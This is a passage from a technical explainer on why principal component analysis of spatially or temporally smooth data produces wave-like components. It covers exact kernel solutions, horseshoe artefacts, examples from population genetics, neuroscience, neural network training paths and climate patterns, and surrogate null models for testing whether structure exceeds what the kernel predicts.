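When similarity reaches across most of the line, the slowest component is close to half a cycle, high at one end and low at the other, which matches no single Fourier mode. A discrete Fourier transform of the half-cycle puts 72% of its power at one cycle, 11.5% at two, 4.8% at three and decreasing amounts at higher frequencies. A plain trend across the number tokens 0 to 999 therefore has some power at every frequency, but the power falls off smoothly and produces no spike at period 10.

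The leading components' share of the variance also depends on how the number of items grows. Szegő's theorem describes a line that gets longer while the similarity of neighbours stays the same. With the halving kernel and a thousand items, the largest eigenvalue is close to 3 and the total variance close to 1,000, so the leading component holds about 0.3% of the variance. If more items are instead packed into a line of fixed length, neighbours become more alike, and a few slow waves hold most of the variance.

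### The exponential kernel solved exactly

Karkada and colleagues work out the fixed-length case for a kernel that falls exponentially. They give each item a position x between −1 and 1, let the number of items go to infinity, and set the similarity of two items a distance Δx apart to exp(−Δx/σ). Here σ is the distance over which similarity falls to 1/e, or about 37%. When σ = 1, that distance is half the length of the line.

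With calculus in place of matrix algebra, an eigenvector becomes a function φ(x), and multiplying by the table becomes integrating φ over the line with weights given by the kernel. For an exponential kernel, subtracting σ² times the second derivative of this integral from the integral itself gives 2σφ. So before centring, any eigenfunction must satisfy φ″ = −k²φ for some number k, and its eigenvalue is 2σ/(1 + σ²k²). The solutions are sines and cosines. The *wavenumber* k is the phase in radians that the wave gains per unit of x, so the wave completes k/π cycles over the line.

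The ends determine which values of k are possible. Every item lies to the left of x = 1. Moving a little to the right from there would increase the distance to all of them equally, and every similarity would shrink at the rate 1/σ. An eigenfunction must therefore satisfy the boundary condition φ′(1) = −φ(1)/σ, and the mirror image of this condition at x = −1. Centring adds a constant to the condition for the cosines and leaves the sines alone. The final components are

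- sin(kx), with tan k = −σk, for components 1, 3, 5 and so on;
- cos(kx) − sin(k)/k, with tan k = k/(1 + σ(1 + σ)k²), for components 2, 4, 6 and so on.

The term sin(k)/k is the average of the cosine over the line, so subtracting it gives a mean of zero. No whole number of cycles solves either equation. Karkada and colleagues scale each wave to the same root-mean-square size and then multiply it by the amplitude

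a = √(2σ/(1 + σ²k²)),

which is the square root of the eigenvalue. The amplitude falls as k rises, so slower waves always come first. For σ = 1 the formulas give these values:

| Component | Wave | k | Cycles over the line | Amplitude a | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sine | 2.03 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 45.2% |
| 2 | Cosine | 3.29 | 1.05 | 0.41 | 19.6% |
| 3 | Sine | 4.91 | 1.56 | 0.28 | 9.2% |
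| 4 | Cosine | 6.36 | 2.02 | 0.22 | 5.6% |

The eigenvalue formula is the same for a ring of the same length, but the ring's wavenumbers are multiples of π. Its two leading components would both have the eigenvalue 0.184. On the line, the two leading eigenvalues are 0.391 and 0.170, so one component dominates.

The leading wave always completes between half a cycle and one cycle, close to half if σ is large and close to one if σ is small. Because it exceeds half a cycle, it peaks before the end of the line. With σ = 1, the peak is at x = 0.77, and items beyond it have lower scores. With σ = 0.1, the last item has the same score as an item only a tenth of the way from the middle to that end. Sorting historical years by their first principal component can therefore put them in the wrong order, even if the data follow the kernel exactly.

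### Horseshoes and other curves

A plot of component 1 against component 2 shows an arch, often called a horseshoe. The components are discrete cosine waves, so if θ runs from 0 to π along the line, component 1 is cos θ and component 2 is cos 2θ, apart from scale. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, the points lie on a parabola.

An item's position on the line determines its scores on both axes. In the idealised case, one can calculate component 2 from component 1 alone, so the vertical axis carries no information about a second variable. A researcher who plots historical years might nonetheless read the horizontal axis as time and mistake the vertical one for a separate factor, such as a war, that distinguishes the middle of the period from its beginning and end.

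The curve bends because similarity levels off with distance. In the three-item example, neighbours are vectors of length 1 with an inner product of 0.5, so they are 1 apart. A and C would be 2 apart on a straight line, but their similarity of 0.25 makes them only 1.22 apart, so B has to lie off to one side. On a longer line, all pairs of distant items have similarity near zero and are almost equally far apart, which is impossible on a straight line.

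Other pairs of components give other *Lissajous curves*, the figures a point traces when it swings horizontally at one frequency and vertically at another. Component 3 against component 1 gives an S-shaped cubic, because cos 3θ = 4cos³θ − 3cos θ. Component 3 against component 2 gives a ribbon that crosses itself once. The two items at the crossing coincide in the plot but are far apart on the line, each a sixth of the way in from one end. Karkada and colleagues find Lissajous curves when they plot word embeddings of historical years.

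The shape can help tell a line from a ring. Greenish warblers live in a ring around the Tibetan plateau, but the populations at its two ends do not interbreed where they meet in Siberia. Genetically, the habitat is therefore a line, and Novembre and Stephens found a horseshoe in a PCA of the birds' genetic markers. The test can fail because a short-range kernel makes the ends of the horseshoe curl inwards, so that it looks more like a closed loop.

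To look for a real second variable, one can fit component 2 as a smooth function of position on the line and examine the residuals. Novembre and Stephens make a related suggestion for genetic studies that use principal components to correct for ancestry. They propose trying squares and higher powers of the early components as well as, or instead of, the later ones.

### Two-dimensional grids

When places on a map form a regular grid and their similarity depends only on displacement, the components are approximately products of two cosine waves, one per direction, cos(πu(i + ½)/N) · cos(πv(j + ½)/N), where i and j are the row and column, and u and v count the half-cycles in each direction. According to Barbarino and colleagues, the eigenvalues in the two-dimensional case behave like samples of a function of two frequencies, apart from a vanishing share of outliers.

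On a square grid with a fading kernel, the components usually come in this order:

| Half-cycles (u, v) | Pattern on the map |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Two gradients at right angles |
| (1, 1) | A saddle, high in two opposite corners and low in the other two |
| (2, 0) plus (0, 2) | A mound or a bowl |
| (2, 0) minus (0, 2) | Another saddle, turned by 45 degrees |

If the kernel is the same in both directions, the two gradients have equal eigenvalues and can be rotated together, like a sine and cosine on a ring, so the compass direction of the leading gradient has no meaning. Novembre and Stephens ran ten simulations of a population that migrated evenly across a square habitat. Component 1 was always a gradient, but its angle varied between runs. The saddle was typically third and the mound fourth. In one run the mound was fifth, and such swaps became more frequent with fewer individuals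 or genetic markers.

The mound and the saddles are the two-dimensional counterparts of the horseshoe. The mound arises here because similarity decays with distance, although on a map it looks like a centre from which something spread.

The order of the components changes on an elongated map. Frequency in each direction is the number of half-cycles divided by the map's extent in that direction, so if a region is three times as long as it is wide, two half-cycles along its length have a lower frequency than one across its width. Component 2 is then the arch along the length, and variation across the width appears only around component 3. A researcher who plots the first two components sees a horseshoe and might wrongly conclude that the data are one-dimensional.

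### Unevenly spaced items

If items are unevenly spaced, the table is not Toeplitz, even if similarity depends only on distance. Suppose A, B and C lie at positions 0, 1 and 3, and similarity again halves with each unit of distance. The similarity is then 0.5 between A and B and 0.25 between B and C. After centring, the components are (1, 0.55, −1.55) and (1, −1.22, 0.22), with 65.6% and 34.4% of the variance.

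These resemble cosine vectors, though they are no longer exact cosines. One still falls from A to C, and the other still falls and then rises. Even spacing gave almost the same shares of variance, 64.3% and 35.7%.

Karkada and colleagues have no formula for irregular positions, so for the 48 contiguous US states they build a table in which the similarity of two states depends only on the distance between their centres, and compute its eigenvectors numerically. These eigenvectors are not exact plane waves, but the leading ones still vary slowly across the map.

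Whether items are evenly spaced also depends on the scale of measurement. If the similarity of two numbers depended on their ratio, 10 and 20 would be as similar as 50 and 100. The numbers from 1 to 100 would then be unevenly spaced on the logarithmic scale that determines their similarity. The components would be waves that oscillate quickly among small numbers and slowly among large ones. A Fourier transform over the numbers themselves would spread each wave over many frequencies.

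The kernel can change near an edge. In one-dimensional simulations by Novembre and Stephens, individuals near either end of the habitat were more similar to each other than their separation alone would predict. A baseline for items on a line or a map should therefore use their actual positions and a kernel estimated from the data, with the kernel's eigenvectors computed numerically. Perfect sines and cosines are the wrong standard because even data with no structure beyond the kernel would not match them.

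## Sinusoidal components in data that do not oscillate

In the 1970s the geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and his colleagues began using PCA to map human genetic variation. They computed the components from the frequencies of gene variants in many populations, then coloured each place on a map by its score on one component. Many of the maps showed gradients and waves, which the group interpreted as traces of ancient migrations. In Europe, the first component changed steadily from southeast to northwest. They took this as evidence that farmers had spread from the Near East about 10,000 years ago, replacing the resident hunter-gatherers with little interbreeding.

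### Waves without a migration event

The ten simulations by Novembre and Stephens in the previous section included no such event. The populations formed a 31 × 31 grid, and neighbours exchanged migrants at the same rate everywhere. Novembre and Stephens sampled a 15 × 15 grid of these populations at 500 positions in the genome and ran PCA on the variant frequencies. The gradients, saddles and mounds on their maps therefore came from local migration alone. Another simulation drew smoothly varying frequencies at random, without modelling ancestry, and produced similar patterns.

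Independent runs often resembled each other. In four of the ten runs the leading gradient lay along the northwest–southeast diagonal, and about 10 of the 45 pairs of runs had roughly the same first two maps. Chance would produce about as many matching pairs, because two gradients with random angles and arbitrary signs lie within 20 degrees of each other 22% of the time. Two species can therefore have matching gradients without having gone through the same migration.

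Significance tests do not screen out the waves either. Novembre and Stephens simulated 50 individuals from a line of 100 populations, with 1,000 genetic markers. They applied a test by Patterson, Price and Reich that compares each eigenvalue with what an unstructured population would produce. Twelve of the 49 possible components were significant at the 5% level. The genes changed gradually along the line, with no group boundaries, but twelve significant components would have implied thirteen groups if the populations had been separate. With more data, more components would pass, because the test's null model has no spatial similarity. In a commentary, *Principal component analysis of genetic data*, Reich, Price and Patterson (2008) acknowledged that the famous gradients may have other interpretations.

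Only the first two waves are visible in the greenish warbler data, whose horseshoe appeared in the previous section. The dataset is small, with 62 markers for 105 birds from 26 sites. Novembre and Stephens left out five sites away from the main ring, fitted an ellipse to the other 21 and measured each bird's position along it. The first component followed position, and the second followed distance from the middle of the range. The third mainly reflected differences among birds in eastern Siberia, and later ones looked like noise. Simulations with few markers and individuals also lose the higher waves, so a missing third wave is weak evidence against a simple kernel.

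### What a real expansion does to the map

A gradient can arise without an expansion, but this does not rule one out. In *Principal Component Analysis under Population Genetic Models of Range Expansion and Admixture*, François, Currat and colleagues (2010) simulated the spread of farming across Europe on a grid of 64 × 42 cells, with migration rates that depended on the terrain. Farmers set out from Anatolia, in the southeast, 400 generations before the present. When they replaced the hunter-gatherers completely, the leading gradient ran from southwest to northeast, at right angles to the expansion, in 19 of 20 runs. Expansions that started in Spain also produced a gradient at right angles to their direction in all ten runs.

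The proposed explanation is *allele surfing*, in which a gene variant that happens to be common in one part of an advancing front travels forward with that part. Populations on the left and right flanks of the expansion therefore become more different from each other than populations at different distances from its source.

The direction of a gradient is therefore a poor guide to the direction of a migration. In these simulations, complete replacement from the southeast did not usually produce the southeast–northwest gradient seen in the real European data, though other histories, including ones with interbreeding, remain possible. Expansion did affect the gradient's orientation, which was consistent across the simulated expansions but varied from run to run under uniform migration on a square.

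### Removing the spatial similarity

To find real boundaries between populations, geneticists can try to subtract the similarity that comes from proximity alone. Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012) developed a method for this, spatial factor analysis, in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation in Population Genetic Data*. The method models the genetic data as a few factors plus noise. The noise for two individuals has correlation exp(−d²/θ), where d is the distance between them and θ sets how far the correlation reaches.

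The method first multiplies the data by a matrix that would make this noise independent. It then finds the leading components of the result, reverses the multiplication and extracts the final factors. The researchers tried it on a simulated line of populations like that of Novembre and Stephens, with θ in units of the average distance between sites. At θ = 0.1 the third wave disappeared, at 0.2 the second disappeared too, and at 0.3 all three maps were flat.

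In a second simulation, a barrier separated two lines of 50 populations each. Ordinary PCA gave a horseshoe, with a jump in the first component at the barrier. Spatial factor analysis with θ near 0.32 removed the horseshoe and left two distinct clusters.

θ is difficult to choose. Frichot and colleagues picked the value that best separated the groups, as measured by Wilks' lambda. This is reasonable in a simulation with two known populations, but in real data it favours whichever scale makes the proposed groups look most distinct. For 418 people from 27 Asian populations, PCA produced a horseshoe with no visible breaks. The corrected analysis showed one cluster in Central Asia and another in East Asia, with the Uyghur and Hazara samples in between. This analysis used a θ of 0.01, a tenth of the value that had left two of three waves in place in the first simulation. The two values are not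 strictly comparable because the geography was different, but the correction may have removed only part of the spatial similarity. A large θ, on the other hand, can flatten a smooth gradient that a real event created.

### Smooth and shifted signals in the brain

In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Shinn showed that neuroscientists face the same problem when they apply PCA to recordings over time. Dyer and Kording's commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), explains that oscillating components appear both when signals are smooth in time or space and when brief signals occur at slightly different times.

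Smoothing creates covariance between nearby values. Suppose a researcher replaces each value in many recordings of pure noise with the average of five consecutive values. Two smoothed values d time steps apart share 5 − d of the original values, so their covariance is proportional to 5 − d and reaches zero at d = 5. Because this covariance depends only on d, it is translation-invariant on a line, and the principal components are approximately waves. If the averaging window covers much of the recording, a few slow waves hold most of the variance, although the noise had no rhythm. Dyer and Kording point out that researchers found Fourier components in natural images decades ago for the same reason, because neighbouring parts of an image tend to be alike.

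Shifts in time work differently. The argument comes from an appendix by Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016), in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*. Suppose all neurons respond to an event with the same pulse z(t), which neuron i scales by a factor aᵢ. One component is enough to describe all of them. Now let neuron i respond slightly early or late, so that its activity is aᵢ z(t + τᵢ). For a small shift, a Taylor expansion gives

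aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢτᵢ z′(t),

where z′ is the slope of the pulse. The population now has two patterns over time, z and z′. Let a be the list of the weights aᵢ and b the list of the products aᵢτᵢ. If these lists are perpendicular, the covariance matrix of the neurons is approximately

aaᵀ⟨z²⟩ + bbᵀ⟨z′²⟩,

where the angle brackets are averages over time. The mixed terms contain the average of z·z′, which is zero for a pulse that begins and ends at the same level. Each remaining term is one component.

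The slope of a single bump is positive on the way up and negative on the way down, so the second component looks like one cycle of a wave. The next term in the expansion contains the bump's second derivative, which changes sign twice. PCA therefore returns a series of increasingly wavy components, even though each neuron's activity has only one bump.

These extra components need not be small. For example, if neurons share a bell-shaped pulse of equal strength and their shifts have a standard deviation half that of the pulse, the approximation gives a second eigenvalue one eighth of the first before centring. If the shifts are normally distributed, the exact ratio is about a tenth, and the third eigenvalue is about a hundredth of the first.

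Kobak and colleagues found this pattern in recordings of 832 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys deciding which of two vibrations on a fingertip had the higher frequency. The second and third decision-related components closely resembled the first and second time derivatives of the leading one. The researchers judged these two components likely artefacts, because the recordings came from many sessions and the onset of self-timed responses can vary by hundreds of milliseconds.

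In the derivation, dividing a neuron's weight in b by its weight in a gives τᵢ, its shift in time. If shifts caused the second component, the ratio of a neuron's weights on the two components should therefore match its measured delay, up to a common scale. If the ratios and delays are unrelated, the component needs another explanation.

Dyer and Kording cite evidence that jPCA, a method designed to look for rotations, can also find rotating activity where none exists. They also show that principal components reveal little about the data that produced them, since a bell-shaped cloud of points, several clusters and a line drawing of a dinosaur can all have the same components.

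### Random walks

Genetic similarity on a grid and smoothed noise are at least roughly translation-invariant. A random walk is not translation-invariant, but its principal components are also waves. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) studies a walk in which each position is the previous one plus an independent random step with mean zero and an average squared length of 1.

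In a space with very many dimensions, independent steps are almost perpendicular to one another. The inner product of two positions is then approximately the number of steps they have in common. For the first four positions, the Gram matrix before centring is:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Position 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
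| Position 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Position 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The diagonals are not constant, because the walk moves further from its starting point as it continues. But the squared distance between positions s and t is s + t − 2 min(s, t) = |s − t|, which depends only on the number of steps between them. Squared distances determine the centred Gram matrix, so the walk has the same principal components as translation-invariant data whose similarity is a constant minus half the separation. This result therefore does not require strict stationarity, only that the changes between items are translation-invariant.

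Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein find the eigenvalues by working backwards from positions to steps. Let X be the matrix of positions and S the matrix that subtracts each position from the next, so that SX is the matrix of steps. Since the steps are nearly perpendicular and of length 1, XXᵀ is approximately (SᵀS)⁻¹. Away from the ends, multiplying a list x by SᵀS gives

2x(t) − x(t − 1) − x(t + 1).

If x is a wave that gains phase ω per step, then xₜ₋₁ + xₜ₊₁ = 2 cos(ω) xₜ. Subtracting this sum from 2xₜ gives the same wave multiplied by 2(1 − cos ω). The walk's covariance matrix has the same eigenvectors as its inverse, with reciprocal eigenvalues, so the walk's variance along the wave is proportional to 1/(1 − cos ω).

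After centring, component k completes k half-cycles over the n steps, which makes ω equal to πk/n. For a long walk the eigenvalues are then proportional to 1/k². Dividing by their sum gives the share of variance in component k,

6/(π²k²).

The first component explains 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. The first twelve together explain about 95%, however long the walk is.

A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the predicted Lissajous curves. Plotted on its first two components, the walk rises, turns and comes back down, even though in the full space it keeps moving away from every position it has visited. The result depends on having many more dimensions than steps. A walk in a plane has only two components, so PCA shows its path, perhaps rotated.

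Two variants of the random walk matter in practice. If the steps have a constant average direction, called drift, the first component of a long walk follows the drift and the others behave like those of a walk without it. If each random step is instead combined with a move a fraction α of the way back towards the origin, the walk eventually settles at a distance of 1/√(α(2 − α)) step lengths from the origin, about seven for α = 0.01, and keeps wandering at that distance. The similarity between two positions then falls exponentially with their separation in time, as in the kernels of the previous sections.

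When α is 1, the positions are independent and all components should have the same variance. The measured variances still decline from first to last, because random variation makes some larger than others and PCA sorts them by size. Eigenvalues can therefore decline even when the true variances are equal.

### The path of a network during training

Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps. To see the path the parameters take, researchers save them at intervals and run PCA on these checkpoints. The path usually looks smooth, and according to Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein the first two components typically account for over 80% of the variance. This is not enough to conclude that training takes place almost entirely in a plane.

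Two principal components capture 76% of the variance of a random walk without drift, however many dimensions it moves through. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared the theory with the training of three image classifiers, ranging from a linear model to ResNet-50, a deep network with about 25 million parameters. In all three, the eigenvalues and projected paths resembled those of a random walk with drift. Training was not random, since the classifiers did learn to classify images, but the smooth curve and the large share of variance are not evidence of what they learned or of distinct phases in their training.

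The turning points on these curves may still carry information. A commenter on *the purposeful drunkard*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if a system develops in stages, the first component tends to track how far development has progressed. The second component then tends to turn near the midpoint of development, which can be far from the midpoint in time. The commenter reports seeing this in a few systems but says the proof is unfinished.

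A random walk with a changing pace partly supports this idea. Suppose half of the total squared movement happens in the first tenth of training and the rest is spread evenly over the remaining nine tenths. With evenly timed checkpoints, the second component turns 40% of the way through training. At a steady pace it would turn at 50%. The early movement therefore shifts the turning point toward 10%, where half of the squared movement is complete, but only part of the way, and nothing special happens to the walk at 40%. A researcher who suspects that a turning point marks a new stage needs independent evidence, such as a sudden change in the network's errors.

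### Climate patterns

Climate scientists use PCA to find recurring patterns in quantities such as air pressure, and call the resulting maps *empirical orthogonal functions*. They often name these maps and treat them as modes of the climate. Shields, DeSantis and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and alternatives to empirical orthogonal functions for earth system data*, stress that the mathematical patterns are distinct from physical processes and depend on the region and period a researcher selects.

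Patterns with similar variances can also swap ranks. In observation-based data for the Southern Hemisphere winter, the two Pacific South American patterns differ by only about one percentage point in their share of the variance. Across 17 sets of climate simulations, the share of runs in which the two swapped ranks ranged from 0% to 93%, although these rates depend heavily on which runs are sampled. Part of the near-tie may arise because the data cover every longitude and so form a ring, on which a sine and a cosine of the same frequency have equal variance.

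Shields and colleagues also computed patterns for overlapping hundred-year periods between 1850 and 2100. The leading North Atlantic pattern was fairly stable, with correlations above 0.8 for 88% to 100% of the pairs of periods, depending on the simulation. The third pattern, the Scandinavian, correlated that strongly for only 30% to 44% of the pairs.

A random diffusion process can serve as the null model for judging whether such a pattern needs a specific explanation. Its disturbances arise everywhere by chance and spread equally in all directions, which makes nearby places alike and produces large-scale patterns whose shapes depend on the region. After fitting the process to the observed data, one looks for patterns that account for much more variance than it predicts. A map with two opposing centres does not by itself call for a specific explanation if the fitted process produces an equally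 strong one.

### Where the cases differ

In all of these cases, items close together in space or time are alike, but for different reasons:

| Data | Why nearby items are alike | What someone might infer from the waves |
|---|---|---|
| Genes on a map | Neighbouring populations exchange migrants | An ancient expansion |
| Smoothed recordings | Neighbouring moments share the same noise | A rhythm in the brain |
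| Shifted responses | Each pulse lasts longer than a moment | Several separate neural signals |
| Training checkpoints | Each set of parameters is the last one plus a small change | Phases of learning |
| Air pressure | Disturbances spread to nearby places | A distinct physical process |

Shifted responses fit the general theory least well. The pulse occurs at a particular time, so the similarity of two moments depends on when they occur relative to the pulse as well as on how far apart they are. The components oscillate during the pulse and fade to zero on either side, whereas those of a random walk oscillate over its whole length.

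The similarity itself is also more informative in some cases than in others. The kernel of smoothed noise reflects only the researcher's choice of filter. In genetics, it reflects how far people or birds typically moved before they reproduced, and the shifts between neurons are real differences in timing.

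## What a null model must keep and what it must destroy

In all of these cases, the waves would stand out against a null model in which neighbouring items are unrelated, but not against one in which they are alike. A good null model keeps the ordinary causes of a pattern and destroys only the cause a researcher wants to credit. *Surrogate time series* (Schreiber and Schmitz, 2000) describes the goal as finding the least interesting explanation that the data do not exclude. Datasets generated from a null model are called *surrogates*.

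### Five null models, from the weakest to the strictest

*White noise* is the weakest null model. It replaces every value in the dataset with an independent random number drawn from a distribution with the same mean and variance as that value's feature. This tests whether the items are unrelated, and nearly all real data differ from this null. The geneticists' significance test in the previous section used a null of this kind.

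A *permutation null* keeps the real vectors but assigns them to the items at random, so January might get September's vector. This tests whether the order of the items matters. Shuffling preserves clusters and outliers but destroys smoothness. In many brain recordings, power falls as frequency rises, and *Evaluation of Phase-Amplitude Coupling in Resting State Magnetoencephalographic Signals* points out that neither shuffled data nor Gaussian noise has this property. Schreiber and Schmitz consider independence an uninteresting hypothesis for most time series.

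*Circular shifts* move each feature around the ring by its own random number of steps. For example, one feature's values might all move three months later and another's seven months later. This keeps each feature's pattern over the year, including its smoothness, but destroys the alignment between features, so it tests whether the features are coordinated. In the example with four seasons and two features, the eigenvalues were 16 and 4, which flattened the circle. Shifting one feature by one or three seasons gives 18 and 2, and shifting it by two gives 16 and 4 again. These shifts flatten the circle at least as much as the original data did, so the flattening is no evidence that the two features are coordinated.

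Shifting the features is a poor test of a circle of months, because each feature is still a smooth function of the month and the twelve points usually still form a loop. Shifts work better when the items are moments in time and the ring represents something else, such as the direction an animal is facing. Shifting each neuron's recording by a different amount of time breaks up the ring, because the neurons' combined activity at one moment no longer matches a single direction. *CANNs* (He, Tuerhong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that searches for rings in neural recordings and includes a shuffle control.

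On a sphere, a random rotation replaces the random shift. *Methods for decoding cortical gradients of functional connectivity* uses 1,000 random rotations to judge whether two maps of the brain's surface match. The rotated maps are as smooth as the originals, so the test accounts for the fact that unrelated maps with broad gradients often correlate.

*Phase randomisation* keeps the strength of every wave in a feature, gives each wave a random phase and adds the waves up again. This tests whether the similarity at each separation accounts for all the structure in the data. Applying the same random phases to all features preserves the covariances between them, while drawing separate phases for each feature destroys those covariances. *Towards a new approach to reveal dynamical organization of the brain* uses both versions. The version with separate phases can be a better baseline than white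 noise for deciding how many principal components to keep. *Data-driven denoising in spinal cord fMRI with principal component analysis* generates 500 such datasets and compares their eigenvalues with the real ones. Since these datasets are as smooth as the recordings, smoothness alone no longer makes a component significant.

Phase randomisation, like the Fourier transform, treats the data as a ring, with the last value next to the first. If these two values differ, the jump between them contains power at all frequencies, and randomising the phases spreads that power over the whole surrogate as fine ripples. In an example by Schreiber and Schmitz, a series of 1,500 values had a jump equal to only 0.45% of its total power, but its surrogate was visibly rougher than the series. Cutting the series to 1,350 values with matching ends removed the extra roughness. By the same measure, the jump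 for a straight line over the numbers 0 to 999 is 1.2% of total power.

Surrogates can also have a different distribution of values from the data, so a feature that is never negative can become negative. Methods that restore the original values introduce other errors. Schreiber and Schmitz show that a common one reduces the power in the main peak, which would make a spike in the real data look more significant than it is. *Revisiting algorithms for generating surrogate time series* (2011) finds that such methods can also leave the phases correlated, so that tests miss real effects.

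The *matched-kernel null* is the strictest. It keeps the average similarity at each separation and makes everything else random. To generate a surrogate with D features, one builds a table from these averages and finds its unit-length eigenvectors. Each feature is a sum of these eigenvectors, each multiplied by an independent normal random number with variance λ/D, where λ is the eigenvector's eigenvalue. On average, the surrogates' Gram matrix equals the table. Neuroscientists use similar nulls. *The cellular correlates and adolescent reorganisation of cortical myelination networks* compares brain maps with 1,000 surrogates that match them in how much two regions differ at each distance.

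### Estimating the kernel

On a ring of N items, the estimate at separation d is the average of all entries of the Gram matrix G that are d steps apart:

c̄(d) = (1/N) · Σ G(n, n + d), with the sum running over all items n.

On a line of N items, only N − d pairs are d steps apart, so the estimates become unreliable at large separations. Centring also makes the values along each diagonal of a line's Gram matrix uneven, so it is safer to average the squared distances between items at each separation, multiply the averages by −½ and centre the resulting table. If this table has negative eigenvalues, which no Gram matrix can have, one can set them to zero before generating surrogates.

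The fit of the average is

R² = 1 − Σ [G(n, m) − c̄(n − m)]² / Σ [G(n, m) − Ḡ]²,

where both sums run over all pairs of different items and Ḡ is the average over those pairs. An R² of 1 means that the table is exactly translation-invariant. In the weekday table with the raised weekend similarity of 0.6, the average for neighbours is 0.514 and R² is 98.7%. Shuffling the day names reduces it to about 14% on average.

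These sums should exclude the diagonal. If seven items have similarity 1 with themselves and all other entries are random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, including the diagonal gives an R² of about 94%, even though the table has no structure.

In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) apply this kind of averaging to several datasets. For the months in Wikipedia text, the averaged kernel explains 87% of the variation in how strongly two names are associated. For the 24 major and minor chords in Bach's chorales, the counterpart of translation invariance is that transposing or inverting two chords together leaves their association unchanged. Averaging over pairs related in this way explains 82.2% of the variation. For 188 stars and constellations in the language model Mistral Large 2, they grouped pairs by angular separation in the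 sky, in steps of 10 degrees. The group averages explain 49% of the variation in the model's Gram matrix, against 0.2% when the names are shuffled.

### Choosing a statistic that can change

A null model can't test a statistic that has the same value in every surrogate. For items on a ring, this rules out several natural choices:

| Null model | Power at each frequency | PCA eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
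| White noise | Changes | Change |
| Permutation of items | Changes | Identical |
| Circular shift of each feature | Identical | Change |
| Phase randomisation, separate phases | Identical | Change |
| Phase randomisation, shared phases | Identical | Identical |
| Matched kernel | Same on average | Vary around the kernel's prediction |

The original weekday table illustrates the problem with permutations. Its leading pair of components accounts for 61.6% of the variance. Shuffling the day labels reorders the table's rows and columns in the same way, which reorders the entries of each eigenvector but does not change the eigenvalues. Every shuffle gives the same 61.6%, so the p-value is 1.

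A permutation test needs a statistic that depends on the order, such as the share of variance in waves that complete one cycle per week. This share is also 61.6% for the calendar order, but its average over all shuffles is 33.3%, because shuffling spreads the variance equally, on average, over the six non-constant modes, and two of them have this frequency. The calendar order gives a higher share than any other circular order.

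That result is still not very informative. Seven days have 5,040 orders, but rotating or reversing an order leaves its share unchanged, so only 360 are distinct. The p-value therefore can't be lower than 1/360, or about 0.003, however many shuffles a researcher runs. Four seasons have only three distinct circular orders, so their p-value can't be lower than 1/3. Twelve months have almost 20 million such orders.

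A much weaker regularity gives the same p-value. In the nearly tied weekday table, neighbouring days have similarity 0.201 and all other pairs 0.2, yet calendar order is again the best of the 360 orders. So when Storan and colleagues find that the real months match a theoretical circle much better than shuffled months do, they have mostly confirmed that neighbouring months are alike.

Researchers also have to choose the statistic without looking at the result they want to test, as Schreiber and Schmitz stress. If a single feature over a thousand items is white noise, the strongest of its 500 frequencies will have about 6.8 times the average power. A frequency chosen in advance would have that much power in about one case in 900. A researcher who picks the highest peak and then tests it should compare it with the highest peak in each surrogate, wherever that peak falls.

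*Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions* follows this rule. The study tested whether any of the ten leading components of neural recordings tracked the evidence for a decision. Its statistic was the strongest correlation among the ten, computed the same way for the real data and for surrogates that kept the covariances across time, neurons and conditions.

### What counts as excess

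The averaged kernel of the original weekday table is 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the same numbers that define the table, so the matched-kernel null predicts the 61.6% share exactly. Only a departure from this prediction counts as *excess structure*, and this table has none.

With the stronger link between Saturday and Sunday, the averaged kernel predicts two equal eigenvalues of 1.37, which together hold 62.8% of the variance. The real eigenvalues are 1.40 and 1.34. They hold the same share, so the departure from the kernel appears in the gap between them rather than in their total. Subtracting the kernel from the table shows that the gap comes from the weekend link, since it leaves 0.086 between Saturday and Sunday and −0.014 between every other pair of neighbouring days.

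The stars and constellations have a larger excess. In Mistral Large 2, the first component mostly separates stars from constellations. A kernel that depends only on angular separation could not produce this split, because it does not distinguish between the two kinds of object.

A departure may also be sampling error. With D independent, normally distributed features, the measured variances of two components whose true variances are equal will differ by about 2.5/√D of their size on average. This is 25% for 100 features and 8% for 1,000. The gap in the weekend example is 4%, which chance would produce on average with about 3,600 features. Features in a real network are correlated, so their effective number is smaller than their count.

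Storan and colleagues report eigenvalues of 2.17 and 1.59 for the yearly pair of months. To estimate the uncertainty in each eigenvalue, they divided the text into 40 segments, drew 40 at random with replacement and recomputed the eigenvalues, repeating this 300 times. This resampling can't show whether the gap between the two eigenvalues is real, because PCA sorts eigenvalues by size, so the gap is never negative. Surrogates generated from the averaged kernel show how large a gap to expect when the true eigenvalues are equal.

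The same group used simulations from a fitted kernel to explain a weak result. In four astronomy guidebooks, the leading components of the word associations placed 39 celestial objects roughly on a sphere, with an average match to their true positions of 0.55, where 1 is perfect. In Mistral Large 2, the match was 0.92. The researchers simulated 1,000 sets of word counts of the same size, assuming the kernel fitted to the books was correct. The match in the real books was better than in most of these simulations, so its weakness is not evidence against the kernel. With 32 to 64 times as much text, the simulations reached 0.92.

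Components with nearly equal variance mix with each other, so comparing them one by one can create a false excess. A better test compares the plane that a pair spans, or measures how much of each component lies in the waves of one frequency. Storan and colleagues rotate each predicted plane to fit the real one before comparing positions. They also fit the rotation when the labels are shuffled, which raises the average match for shuffled chords from about zero to 0.40. The real chords score 0.98.

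### When the null absorbs the effect

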